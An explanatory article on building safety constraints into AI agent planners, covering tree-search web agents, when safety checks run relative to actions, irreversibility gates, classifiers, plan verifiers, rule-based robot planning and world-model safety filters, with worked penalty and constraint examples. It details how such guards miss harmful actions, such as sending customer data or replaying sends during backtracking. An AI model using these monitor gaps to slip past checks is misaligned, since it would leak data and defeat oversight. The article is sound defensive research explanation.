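# Safety constraints in an AI planner's value function: blocking privacy and security violations at inference time

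## What a planner's value function is, and the proposal to put safety rules in it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. It can click links, fill in forms, run searches and send messages. The simplest agents read the current page, take one action, and then read the next page. Other agents plan by generating several possible actions, estimating how well each would turn out, and then choosing one. The planner is the part of the agent that compares these options. Its estimates come from a value function, which takes a situation and returns a number.

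Value functions are familiar from game-playing programs, where they estimate the chance of winning. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) used one to guide an agent through websites by estimating its chance of completing the user's task. In two short passages, they also suggested that the value function could include safety rules, so that the planner would avoid plans that destroy or leak data. Understanding this suggestion requires knowing how the planner works.

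### States, actions and scores

Suppose an office assistant has access to a company's customer file, and a user asks it to email a supplier an update about a delivery.

The *state* is everything about the situation at a given moment, including the pages the assistant has open, the current draft and the contents of the underlying databases. The assistant sees only part of the state, called an *observation*, such as a screenshot. An *action* is a single step that leads from one state to another, such as opening the order record, typing into the draft, attaching a file or pressing "send".

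The *proposer* is the language model that suggests actions. (Research papers mostly call it the policy, which could be confused with a security policy here.) Language models generate text with some randomness, so a planner can query the proposer several times in the same state and get different suggestions. The value function rates the states these suggestions lead to, and a *search* procedure determines which state to look at next and when to stop.

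Koh and colleagues write the value function as

v_t = f_v(I, {o_1, …, o_t}), a number between 0 and 1,

where I is the user's instruction and o_1 to o_t are the observations up to step t. The number estimates the reward, and on the benchmarks they used the reward is 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 if it has not. Nothing else enters into it, so it is purely a *task score*.

Suppose the assistant has two drafts to choose from. One gives the supplier the order number and the new delivery date. The other gives the same details but attaches the customer file because it contains the delivery address. Either email would do the job, so a task score would not rank the first one higher. To distinguish them, the planner needs another estimate, a *safety value*, which predicts whether a state or partial plan will stay free of violations, or how likely it is to do so. In this case, the violation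 would be breaking a rule against sending customer data outside the company.

All of this happens at inference time, when the trained model is in use and its weights (the numbers that training sets) are fixed. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes training from inference by how each uses rewards. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm uses rewards to make lasting changes to the weights, while in search, rewards guide the work on one problem and leave the model unchanged. An operator could therefore add a safety rule to a value function, or reword it, without retraining anything. However, the proposer learns nothing from the rule. If it tends to suggest attaching the customer file, it will keep doing so, and the planner will have to catch it each time.

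### Best-first search over web pages

Koh and colleagues' planner runs a best-first search, which keeps a queue of candidate states and always explores the most promising one next.

1. The planner takes the highest-ranked state out of the queue, which at the start holds only the page the agent is on.
2. A multimodal model (one that reads images as well as text) scores that state. If the score beats all earlier ones, the planner records the state as the best so far.
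3. If the score reaches a preset threshold, or the planner has used up its budget of states, the search ends and the agent goes to the best state on record.
4. Otherwise, unless the path has already reached its maximum length, the proposer supplies several candidate actions. The planner executes each of them and adds the resulting states to the queue.
5. The planner backtracks to whichever state now ranks highest, and the next round begins.

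A new state joins the queue with its parent's score, because scoring each one immediately would require more backtracking, which is slow. Sibling states therefore start with equal scores, and the planner can't tell which are better until it returns to them. To backtrack, it resets the environment and replays all the actions that led to the state it wants. The browser's "back" button would be faster, but it can lose the scroll position and any typed text. The planner therefore scores a state only after carrying out the action that produced it. This is harmless if the action was scrolling, but can do harm if it was sending an email.

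The planner samples 20 outputs from the proposer, counts how often each action appears, and keeps the most frequent actions as candidates.

The planner also scores states by sampling. In the main experiments, the value function is a specially prompted version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model receives the user's instruction, recent screenshots, the list of actions so far and the address of the current page. It outputs whether the agent has succeeded and, if not, whether it is on the right track. Success counts as 1, being on the right track as 0.5 and anything else as 0. The planner collects 20 of these verdicts, each with its own written reasoning, and averages their scores. For example, if a half-finished email received six verdicts of "success", twelve of "on the right track" and two of "failure", its score would be (6 + 6 + 0) / 20 = 0.6.

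Averaging more verdicts raised the agent's success rate. On a subset of 200 tasks, it solved 28.5% with one verdict per state, 32.5% with five and 37.0% with twenty. A single verdict can take only three values and varies from one sample to the next, whereas an average of 20 changes in steps of 0.025, so the planner can use it to rank the states in its queue.

Koh and colleagues set the maximum depth at five actions, the branching factor (candidates per state) at five and the budget at 20 states per search. One search can therefore require up to 400 verdicts. They also stopped each run after five executed actions, which made some of the longer tasks impossible to complete.

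The main test was VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on working imitations of a classified-ads site, a Reddit-style forum and a shop. A GPT-4o agent solved 18.9% of the tasks without search and 26.4% with it. Extra steps alone did not close the gap, since an agent without search that was allowed 30 actions solved only 19.8%. The largest relative gain came on tasks of medium length, which take a person four to nine actions, where the rate rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. On WebArena, an older set of 812 tasks, search raised the rate from 15.0% to 19.2%. People solve 89% of VisualWebArena tasks and 78% of WebArena tasks.

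By construction, a value function can only choose among the states that the proposer's suggestions lead to, even if it includes safety rules. A safety rule could reject the email with the customer file, but the proposer would still have to suggest the email without it. One of the smaller experiments is consistent with this limit. On the 200-task subset, the researchers replaced GPT-4o's verdicts with the benchmark's own check of whether the task was complete, and the success rate rose only from 37.0% to 43.5%. Two other factors may also have limited the gain: the check gives no credit for partial progress, which makes it a poor guide in the middle of a task, and the search tree was small.

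### Tree search for agents since 2024

These figures are from 2024, and the models and search methods have changed since. In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) collected WebArena results for several tree-search agents that all run on GPT-4o. Koh and colleagues' agent scored 19.2%, *Branch-and-Browse* (2025) 35.8% and WebOperator 54.6%. WebOperator also uses best-first search, but it ranks actions by their safety as well as their expected reward and delays those that look destructive.

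Search does not account for all of that climb. Dihan and colleagues tested their agent on 155 WebArena tasks, adding components in stages. The starting version, which generated one action at a time and did not search, already solved 47.7%. Filtering out invalid actions and generating more varied candidates raised the rate to 54.8%, but adding a plain tree search lowered it to 51.6%. Better rules for selecting actions and more careful backtracking then brought it to 60.0%. The gain from search seems to depend heavily on the details, and Wei and colleagues reach a similar view from the wider literature. They conclude that search helps when something can reliably check the outcome, as unit tests do for code, and adds little to open-ended tasks without such a check.

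A planner can also look ahead without acting on the real website by using a world model, which predicts the state an action will lead to. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes between world models that simulate candidate futures for the planner to choose from and those that screen actions the agent has already proposed.

In the most recent design, Meta's TreeFlex, the language model that does the work also picks which saved state to resume, using a short summary of each state instead of a score. It then writes an instruction for what to do there. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFlex*, object to scores because they rate each state in isolation, although a state's usefulness changes as other branches turn up new evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, TreeFlex resolved 54.9% of the tasks. FoldAgent, which delegates subtasks to temporary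 branches and keeps only a report of each, resolved 43.3% with the same base model. TreeFlex took 29.3 minutes per attempt, compared with 6.4 for FoldAgent. The 2024 safety proposal is hard to apply to TreeFlex because there is no score for each state in which to include a rule. A safety check would have to go elsewhere, perhaps in the software that validates the model's calls and restores saved states.

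*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested current web agents on 300 tasks across 20 applications, including an email client, a file store and a system for managing customers and suppliers. The office in the example is therefore close to what researchers test. The best two agents, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3% of the tasks. The tasks differ from those of 2024, so this figure does not measure progress since then.

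### The proposal

Koh and colleagues discuss safety among their method's limitations. They define destructive actions as those that irreversibly change a website's state and are hard to backtrack from, such as placing an order in an online shop. They write that in a real deployment, the search would have to exclude these actions. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, could predict when an action is destructive, and the planner would then not expand those states. If the operator knows the application well, for instance that certain pages are off limits, hand-written rules could exclude these actions "with high accuracy". They also mention training a world model and searching within it, or using the method only in settings such as programming, where the agent can undo its actions.

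The broader impact statement at the end of the paper contains a more general version of the proposal. It describes the value function as "a natural way to encode safety constraints at inference time" and again gives the example of classifiers, which the developer would integrate with the value function to prevent destructive actions or violations of privacy and security policies.

The case for putting safety rules in the value function is practical. A tree-search planner already scores intermediate states before it commits to a path, so a safety check can be part of that scoring. Koh and colleagues contrast this with an agent that makes several complete attempts at a task and then picks the best. That agent can rate an attempt only after finishing it, when any damage has already been done. The contrast is fair but limited, because their own planner also acts before it scores, though only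 one step at a time.

Blocking privacy violations is harder than blocking destructive actions. You can often tell from the action itself whether it is destructive, as with a click on "place order", but privacy depends on what information goes to whom. In the office example, both drafts end with the same click on "send", which is irreversible but is also what the user asked for. A classifier that judged only that click would block both the harmless email and the harmful one, or neither. It would need a rule about the attachment and the recipient, and the paper does not explain how a classifier would represent such a rule. The paper also does not specify how to integrate a classifier with the value function. The classifier's output could lower a state's score or remove the state from the queue whatever its score, and the two methods can lead to different choices.

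Koh and colleagues did not test this proposal. They trained no safety classifier, wrote no privacy or security rules and counted no violations. All their experiments, including those that vary the budget, depth and value function, measure the share of tasks the agent completes. They present the idea as a possibility, call for further research and state that the current system is not meant for practical deployment.

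The value function's prompt sorts tasks into finding information, navigating to a page and modifying content, and explains what counts as success in each. It contains no question about harm, permission or who might see the data. For tasks that modify content, the model must check that the agent has committed the change, so an agent that writes a review but does not click "post" has failed. By that standard, the assistant would succeed if it sent the email with the customer file attached, but fail if it left a careful draft waiting for the user's approval.

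Dihan and colleagues compared tree-search web agents feature by feature and listed the 2024 planner as having no handling of destructive actions. Their own agent includes some handling of them, which covers part of what the proposal asked for, but it has no rules about privacy or security.

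## Checking an action before or after it is carried out

A safety check can prevent an action only if it runs before the action does. In Koh and colleagues' planner, the value function runs afterwards, on the state the action produced.

Suppose the office assistant has a draft open with the customer file attached, and the proposer suggests five next actions, one of which is clicking "send". The planner tries all five. By the time the value function rates the "message sent" page, the supplier already has the file. If the rating is low, the planner leaves that branch, but it can't recall the email.

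Backtracking adds a second problem. The planner returns to a state by replaying earlier actions, so if one of them sent an email, the planner sends it again. This did no harm on the benchmark because the test sites were self-hosted copies that the researchers could reset, but an email sent to a real supplier can't be taken back.

A late check can still prevent some violations, because the problem is often visible a step before the harm. Attaching a file, for instance, is reversible. If the planner scored the draft with the attachment, found that it broke a rule and refused to continue from there, the proposer could not go on to suggest "send". Koh and colleagues suggest that the planner should "prevent node expansion" for flagged states, which can give this kind of protection. It fails when the harmful step is also the first one that shows a problem, as with a single click that makes a private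 folder public. To stop that click, the planner would have to check the action itself, after the proposer suggests it and before the browser executes it.

### Which actions can be undone

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three conditions for restoring the exact state that existed before an action: there is a full record of that state, the agent already has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A sent email fails the third condition even if the sender can delete the message from the server, so a backup cannot remedy a privacy violation.

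Restoring a private file can also erase someone else's work. In one experiment, another person edited a file after the agent did, and restoring the saved copy removed both edits. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, kept the other person's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, it left the conflict unresolved.

Waghmare and Sufi rate tool calls on a five-level scale of how hard they are to undo, from R0 for reading data to R4 for deliberately sending content to outsiders. Calls the system doesn't recognise also count as R4. By default, their gate asks the user before any call rated R2 or higher, which covers everything the agent can't restore exactly. They rated 536 tools with AI help and put 115 in R4. These ratings are open to dispute. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's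 suggestions, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the others as harder to undo.

They then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when the gate would have stepped in. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The gate would have prompted the user about that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separates reading from writing. The gate flags the other 11 only because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have prompted the user 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run, and the simpler rule 1,895 times. A replay can't show whether users would have refused the harmful actions or approved them out of habit.

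### Classifiers and off-limits pages

A classifier can make some of these decisions without asking a person. Dihan and colleagues describe WebGuard, a 2025 classifier that rates a proposed web action as safe, low-risk or high-risk, and blocks or flags the risky ones. They also describe InferAct, which uses a second language model to simulate an action's effect and warns the user before a risky command runs. Both systems run outside the planner and can stop a bad step, but the planner doesn't use their output to look for a better path.

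Hand-written lists of off-limits pages need no prediction. Software can read a link's address and compare it with the list before the assistant clicks. An assistant that can't open the customer file can't attach it. The drawback is that these lists block whole pages, so an assistant that needs one delivery address from the customer file would lose access to all of it. Buttons are also harder to cover than links, because the page's code determines what a button does and the label may not reveal this.

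An action's effect can also depend on settings elsewhere on the page. The user might want the agent to click "place order", but a box ticked in advance could add a subscription. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) presents Veer, a defence that sits between the agent and the website. Veer infers the relevant settings from the page and compares the action's likely consequences with what the user authorised. If the action would exceed that authorisation, Veer changes the state first, then verifies the result on the live page during execution. In the office example, the equivalent would be to remove the attachment before sending the email, so that the task can continue instead of ending when the action is blocked.

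### WebOperator's checks before and after execution

Dihan and colleagues' WebOperator changes the order of the 2024 search. Its queue holds actions the agent has not yet executed. A reward model scores these actions first, and the planner then executes only the one it selects.

Before executing an action, WebOperator uses a simple rule to flag those that could change stored data. It treats scrolling, switching tabs and clicking links as safe. It treats button clicks as potentially destructive unless the label suggests otherwise, as "search" or "refresh" would. It also flags pressing Enter, which often submits a form. Flagged actions are still allowed, but WebOperator prefers reversible ones early in the search and postpones the flagged ones until there is a stronger case for them. If the queue grows too long, it keeps only the flagged action with the highest reward.

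After executing an action, WebOperator inspects the requests that the browser sent to the server. GET requests normally just retrieve data, while POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change it. If the action changed data, the planner marks all earlier states as invalid and makes the current state the new root of the search tree, so it never tries to backtrack to a state that no longer exists.

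The planner backtracks in a second browser tab. It jumps to the nearest page it can reload from its URL and replays the remaining steps. Before each step, it compares the page with a snapshot from the first visit. If they differ, it stops and leaves the main tab unchanged. Dihan and colleagues call this a reliable backup for cases where the rule misses a destructive action, but that seems too strong because both tabs use the same server. If the rule missed a "send", the replay would send the email again unless an earlier mismatch had already stopped it.

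About 37% of the actions that the first check flagged changed stored data. The other 63% were false alarms, which only caused a delay. This figure doesn't measure misses, which matter more for safety. For example, a link that logs the user out would pass the first check.

WebOperator solved 54.6% of WebArena tasks with a budget of twenty steps, but only 24.4% with five. About 40% of its successful tasks required at least one backtrack. When Dihan and colleagues added its handling of destructive actions and the reloadable pages to a plain tree search, overall success on their 155-task subset stayed at 51.6%, rising on the forum tasks and falling on the map tasks. They measured task completion but did not count how many harmful actions the agent avoided.

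In the office example, WebOperator would flag "send" on both drafts, postpone both clicks, and eventually choose the one with the higher reward, regardless of the attachment. After the email was sent, the POST request would confirm that the action was destructive. This second check keeps the planner's search tree accurate, but it comes too late to keep the file from the supplier.

### Verifying a plan while the model is writing it

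Some agents write out a whole plan before they act, which leaves more time to check it. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a formal verifier to reasoning models, which are language models that produce a long chain of working before they answer. The verifier is a program that steps through a list of actions and tests each against an exact description of the task. That description covers the starting state, the goal, any safety constraints, and what each action requires and changes.

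1. The model reasons until it writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often signals a change of direction. The system pauses it there and saves its internal state.
2. In a temporary side branch, the same model lists the actions that its reasoning implies so far.
3. The verifier labels this partial plan as valid, safe but incomplete, or unsafe.
4. The system deletes the side branch and responds to the label. It accepts a valid plan and stops the model. If the plan is safe but incomplete, the model carries on. If it is unsafe, the system adds the verifier's error message to the model's working. When the same error appears at three checkpoints in a row, it tells the model to rethink the whole plan.

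Xu and colleagues tested this on 500 planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and routing deliveries, using three sizes of one model family. They compared it with iterative refinement, a more common method in which the verifier checks each finished plan and the model tries again, for up to three rounds.

| Share of puzzles solved | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no verifier | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
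| Iterative refinement | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Both combined | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from having a verifier at all, though on the 14B model, checking finished plans worked better than stepping in midway through planning. Both methods run before any action takes place, so either could block a harmful plan. They differ mainly in how the model uses its computation.

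The experiments also show that a model's own revisions are a weak substitute for the verifier's feedback. Without that feedback, the models revised an unsafe partial plan by the next checkpoint less than 37% of the time. They also discarded good plans. In one set of puzzles about moving lift passengers, 84.4% of the 32B model's failures came after it had found a valid plan and then replaced it.

In these puzzles, "unsafe" mostly means impossible, such as moving a block that has another on top of it. Xu and colleagues' guarantee covers only the task description they supply, not anything it leaves out or gets wrong. The puzzles are also fully visible and predictable, and a conventional planning program solves all 500. For the office assistant, someone would first have to describe exactly what "send" does, who counts as an outsider and which files hold customer data.

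The side branch also introduces errors. When the researchers compared the extracted plans with human readings of the same reasoning at 128 checkpoints, 87.5% matched. A mismatch can trigger a needless correction or hide a real mistake. It does less harm when the verifier finds a valid plan, because the system returns the exact plan it checked.

### Simulating the action: the Legislated Planner

If nobody can describe the environment exactly, a world model can predict what an action will do. *SafePred* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a computer, predicting immediate and later risks before each action. *SeerGuard* (2026) does something similar for phone apps. It first screens the user's instruction, then the predicted consequences of each action.

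The Legislated Planner, a robotics project, goes further and puts explicit rules inside a tree-search planner. Its developers introduced it to a general audience in Cognizant AI Lab's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026). *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method.

In the simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid to the opposite side. The centre cell is off limits at first. A yellow sign means the robot must first take the cube to a checkpoint cell. If it gets there without entering the centre, the sign turns green and the centre becomes available. If it entered the centre on the way, the sign turns red and the robot must stop. The planner goes through five steps for every push.

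1. *Generate options.* It grows a tree of possible pushes, up to three deep.
2. *Predict the outcome.* The world model encodes the camera image as a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after each push.
3. *Extract the relevant facts.* Small trained models called probes read the cube's position and the sign's colour from the numbers. This produces statements such as "the cube is in cell 4", the centre.
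4. *Apply the rules.* A reasoning program works out what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden given those facts.
5. *Remove illegal actions.* The planner deletes every push with a predicted illegal outcome and chooses from the remaining plans. It executes only the first push, then starts again from a new image.

The fourth step uses defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations and permissions, and "defeasible" means that one rule can override another. Two of the rules are

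R2: cube ⇒_O ¬in_cell(4)

R4: sign(green) ⇒_P in_cell(4), with R4 > R2

The subscript O marks an obligation, P a permission and ¬ a negation. R2 therefore requires the cube to stay out of cell 4, while R4 permits it to enter when the sign is green. R4 takes priority, so the same push can be illegal at one moment and legal at the next. R10 applies after a violation and requires a cube that is already in the centre to leave. An office rule could similarly ban sending customer data outside the company unless a manager has approved it.

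Waldner and colleagues ran each version of the agent 400 times. The version that removed illegal pushes kept the whole cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the version without rules. It reached the goal in 66.2% of runs, while the version without rules almost always did. Much of that gap comes from the design of the task, because breaking the rule turns the sign red and freezes the robot.

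The agent also responded to changes in permission. When it could enter the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time while the sign forbade entry and 53.5% while the sign allowed it. The researchers then added a new rule during the runs, which left the cube in violation in 152 of 400 cases. R10 moved it out by the next step in 114 of those cases. The logic took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning each push took about 12.5 seconds.

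Waldner and colleagues report two difficulties. The first, which they call the *grounding isomorphism gap*, is that the facts given to the logic can be false. The cube's predicted position was off by 3.1 cm on average, in cells about 13 cm wide. In the worst 1% of cases it was off by at least 19 cm, more than a full cell. The planner could therefore approve a push that was predicted to leave the cube in a legal cell but actually moved it into the centre. An agent that received the true positions from the simulator obeyed the rules in 93% of runs, so most of the violations came from errors in prediction and perception. These errors also caused false alarms. R10 triggered an order to move the cube out of the centre 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there.

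A safety margin closed much of this gap. When the planner treated the cube as larger than it was, compliance rose to 88.7% and task success also rose.

The second difficulty, the *ontological isomorphism gap*, is that a rule in words can correspond to several physical constraints. "Stay out of the centre cell" might apply to the cube's midpoint or its whole area, and to where it comes to rest or its entire path. The researchers rescored the same runs under each reading of R2. Compliance was 97.8% if only the midpoint at rest counted and 65.5% if the whole cube counted along its entire path. An engineer who chooses between these readings is in effect deciding what the law requires. A privacy rule leaves similar choices open, such as whether "customer data" covers a single phone number copied into an email.

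### When the simulation is wrong

Prediction has also had mixed results for software agents. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four language models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks under three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without predictions. In the second, it could consult a world model's forecast but was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate blocked any action predicted to cause a violation and made the agent revise it.

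On the digital workflows, which are closer to the office example, the gate raised the safety score of all four models by between 2.7 and 10.1 points out of 100, but task completion fell for three of them. Optional forecasts were much less useful and lowered the safety score of two models. On the household tasks, the gate increased the share of tasks that were both successful and confirmed safe for only one model. The gate also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on the digital workflows and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

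Some of the inconsistency comes from the forecasts. Most actions are harmless, so a world model can be accurate overall and still miss many of the dangerous ones. The forecasts also became less reliable for actions further ahead. But bad forecasts can't be the whole explanation, because the safety gains could persist even when Zhao and colleagues corrupted some of the predictions. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, whatever the forecast contains.

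A wrong prediction is especially dangerous when a safety value depends on it. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, study robots whose safety value is defined by

V(z_t) = min{ l(z_t), max_a V(z_{t+1}) }

Here z_t is the world model's compressed description of the situation at time t, and l is a learned score that is negative when a failure has occurred. The second term is the safety value after the best available action a. V is the lower of the two, so it is negative if the robot has already failed or can no longer avoid failing. A safety filter lets the robot follow its normal plan while the predicted next value stays above a threshold. Otherwise, it switches to a second controller that tries to keep the robot safe.

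The next state in the formula comes from the world model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a vase will stay upright when the arm brushes against it. During training, V learns from this prediction that the situation is safe. In use, the filter applies V to another prediction with the same error, so the value stays high and the filter intervenes too late, perhaps after the vase has tipped too far to recover.

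Warning signals from inside the model can miss its errors. One method trains several predictors and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, but they can all give the same wrong answer. Another compares the value function with the target used to train it, but that target also depends on the faulty model. Cao and Bansal instead use the difference between what the model predicted and what the robot then observed.

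1. After each action, the filter measures the prediction error e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖, the distance between the state inferred from the new observation and the predicted state ẑ_t.
2. From the errors so far, it calculates a radius q that should cover most future errors.
3. It considers every state within that radius of the next prediction and finds the lowest safety value among them.
4. It compares this worst-case value with the threshold.

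For example, the predicted next state might have a safety value of 0.40, well above a threshold of 0.15. The filter still intervenes if a state within the radius has a value of 0.05. When the model predicts well, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. An upper limit on the radius, set from earlier trial runs, keeps the filter from checking states too far from the prediction to be realistic.

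The radius adjusts through a method called adaptive conformal inference:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

α is the target share of errors that may fall outside the radius, α_t is its current working value, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. err_t is 1 if the latest error fell outside and 0 if it didn't. In the experiments α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Starting from 0.2, one error outside the radius lowers α_t to 0.16, so the next radius covers roughly 84% of past errors instead of 80%. An error inside the radius raises α_t to 0.21, which allows a slightly smaller radius.

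Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often prediction errors exceed the radius. With the settings for their simulated arm, the share of errors that do so over T steps is at most 30% plus 17/T, or 47% for a run of 100 steps, with a probability of at least 95%. The proof assumes that new runs resemble the trial runs, which may not hold once the filter starts changing the robot's behaviour. The guarantee covers prediction errors, and they state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

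The researchers first tested the new filter on a simulated car that entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose sharply on entry and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle, while the earlier filters let it crash. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model made only its ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a comparable success rate. When the researchers made the model worse by changing its time steps or delaying its observations, the new filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe, an earlier filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, had fewer failures under these conditions but often stalled before finishing the task.

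In the hardware test, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded attempts with different filters across 480 runs and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the world model received old camera images, the best earlier filter prevented half as many failures as the new one. The new filter's correction took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, but this was fast enough for a robot making 15 decisions a second.

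This work includes no comparable test for web agents, and the method would only partly transfer to them. It detects an error after the robot has acted, which is useful when hundreds of small movements come before a failure. The office assistant could similarly compare each predicted page with the real one as it opened pages and edited the draft. If the predictions were poor, the planner could require a wider margin before clicking "send". But if the world model were accurate about ordinary pages and wrong only about who would receive the email, the first measurable error would come after the email was sent.

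## Penalty, budget or veto: combining a safety rule with the task score

Suppose the planner has a task score v for each candidate plan and a probability p, perhaps from a classifier or a world model, that the plan will break a rule. It can follow only one plan, so it needs a way to weigh v against p. Koh and colleagues did not specify how to do this.

Say the supplier in the office example needs a delivery address, which the assistant can find in the customer file. The assistant has three plans, with these illustrative scores:

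| Plan | Task score v | Violation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| A: attach an extract from the customer file | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B: copy only the address into the email | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| C: send the order number without an address | 0.55 | 0 |

There are four main ways to choose between them:

| Method | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | maximise v − λ × E[violations] | A for λ below about 0.56, B up to 12.5, C above that |
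| Limit on expected violations | maximise E[v] subject to E[violations] ≤ d | for d = 0.05, mostly B and sometimes A |
| Limit on the probability of any violation | maximise v subject to P(any violation) ≤ δ | for δ = 0.05, B |
| Veto | maximise v among the plans the rule allows | C, if the rule allows no risk |

E[…] is the average over possible outcomes and P is a probability. If a plan can break the rule at most once, its expected number of violations is p, the probability that it breaks the rule.

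### Penalties

In a penalty, λ (lambda) is the amount of task score deducted for one violation. At λ = 1, plan A scores 0.70 after the penalty, B 0.78 and C 0.55, so the planner picks B. A's task score is 0.10 higher than B's but its risk is 0.18 higher, so B overtakes A at λ = 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. C overtakes B at λ = 0.25/0.02 = 12.5. B scores highest over a more than twentyfold range of λ, so an operator choosing between these three plans wouldn't need an exact value.

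However, a penalty never rules a plan out. At λ = 12.5, a plan with a 1% chance of a leak loses 0.125, which a higher task score can offset.

The simplest way to carry out the 2024 proposal would be to tell the value function's model to give a score of 0 to any state that breaks a rule. If a state scores v when it is clean and breaks a rule with probability p, its expected score is (1 − p)v = v − pv. This is also a penalty, but a weak one, because its size is v, which is never more than 1. Plan C wins only if the penalty is above 12.5, so a planner using this prompt would not choose it over B.

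A penalty can also include an allowance. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes a system that generates several answers, scores each by its reward minus λ times the amount by which its harm score exceeds a limit d, and picks the highest-scoring one. With ten candidates, over 90% of its answers were safe, compared with 60% for an earlier method, Safe RLHF. If we use p as the harm score and set d at 0.05, plans B and C get no penalty and A's penalty is 0.15λ. B then wins whenever λ is above 0.67, so raising λ further never makes the planner switch to C.

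*The Weakest Link* (2026) analyses a penalty that grows without bound. If the best candidate's score stays finite, that candidate must have zero probability of breaking the rule, so the penalty acts as a prohibition. If every candidate carries some risk, all the scores fall towards minus infinity and no choice can satisfy the rule. At any finite penalty weight, however, the planner can still rank the candidates. Without plan C, it would pick B even at λ = 1,000, where B scores about −19 and A about −199, whereas a veto on any risk would rule out both plans.

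### A limit on the average

The second method comes from the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a series of choices in terms of states, actions, rewards and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The constrained version, which *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) takes from a 1999 work by Altman, adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. An operator could have one limit for privacy violations and another for security violations. With a single cost, the problem is

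max_π J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, J_r is its expected total reward, J_c its expected total cost and d the limit.

The usual way to solve this is to turn the limit back into a penalty. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the formula as

max_π min_{λ≥0} { J_r(π) − λ[J_c(π) − d] }

The price λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is no longer the operator's choice. An algorithm adjusts it after each round:

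λ ← max(0, λ + η(estimated cost − d))

where η sets the size of the step. The price rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

Suppose the office assistant faces the same three plans in task after task, with d = 0.05 and η = 1. λ starts at 0, so the planner picks A. A's risk is 0.15 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.15 per task. After four tasks λ reaches 0.60 and the planner switches to B. B's risk is 0.03 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.03 per task, and two tasks later the planner picks A again. In the long run the planner uses A for one task in six, which makes the average risk exactly 5%, and λ stays near 0.56, the value at which A and B tie.

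Over 600 tasks, this mixture would cause about 30 leaks, compared with 12 if the planner always used B. The average task score would rise from 0.80 to about 0.82. A planner that maximises task score will therefore leak as often as a limit on the average leak rate allows. To avoid this, the operator would have to apply the limit to each plan separately, which would exclude A every time.

A limit on the average also permits rare disasters. A limit of 0.05 leaked records per run, on average, allows one record to leak in one run out of 20, or 50 records in one run out of 1,000. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point about planners in general in *Towards Safe World Models*. They add that limits on averages, limits on probabilities and rules for individual runs are not interchangeable, so a proof about one doesn't carry over to the others.

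Many of these formulas also discount future costs, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a leak ten steps ahead counts only 35% as much as a leak now. This works badly for the office assistant, because it usually sends the email last. Setting γ to 1 removes the discount.

### A limit on the probability, and tail risk

The third method, a chance constraint, limits the probability that a plan causes any violation. At δ = 0.05, plan A exceeds the limit, and B has the better score of the remaining two. The limit has to cover the whole plan rather than each action. If each step of a ten-step plan carries an independent 2% risk, every step is below 5%, but the chance of at least one violation is about 18%.

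A probability limit ignores how bad a violation is. It ranks the pattern that leaks 50 records in 0.1% of runs ahead of the one that leaks a single record in 5% of runs. Tail-risk measures account for severity, and the most common is *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average result over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Over the worst 1% of runs, the first pattern leaks five records on average and the second leaks one, so the order reverses. CVaR adds little when each run is only counted as having a violation or not. Over the worst 10% of runs, plans A, B and C average 1, 0.2 and 0 violations, the same order as their probabilities.

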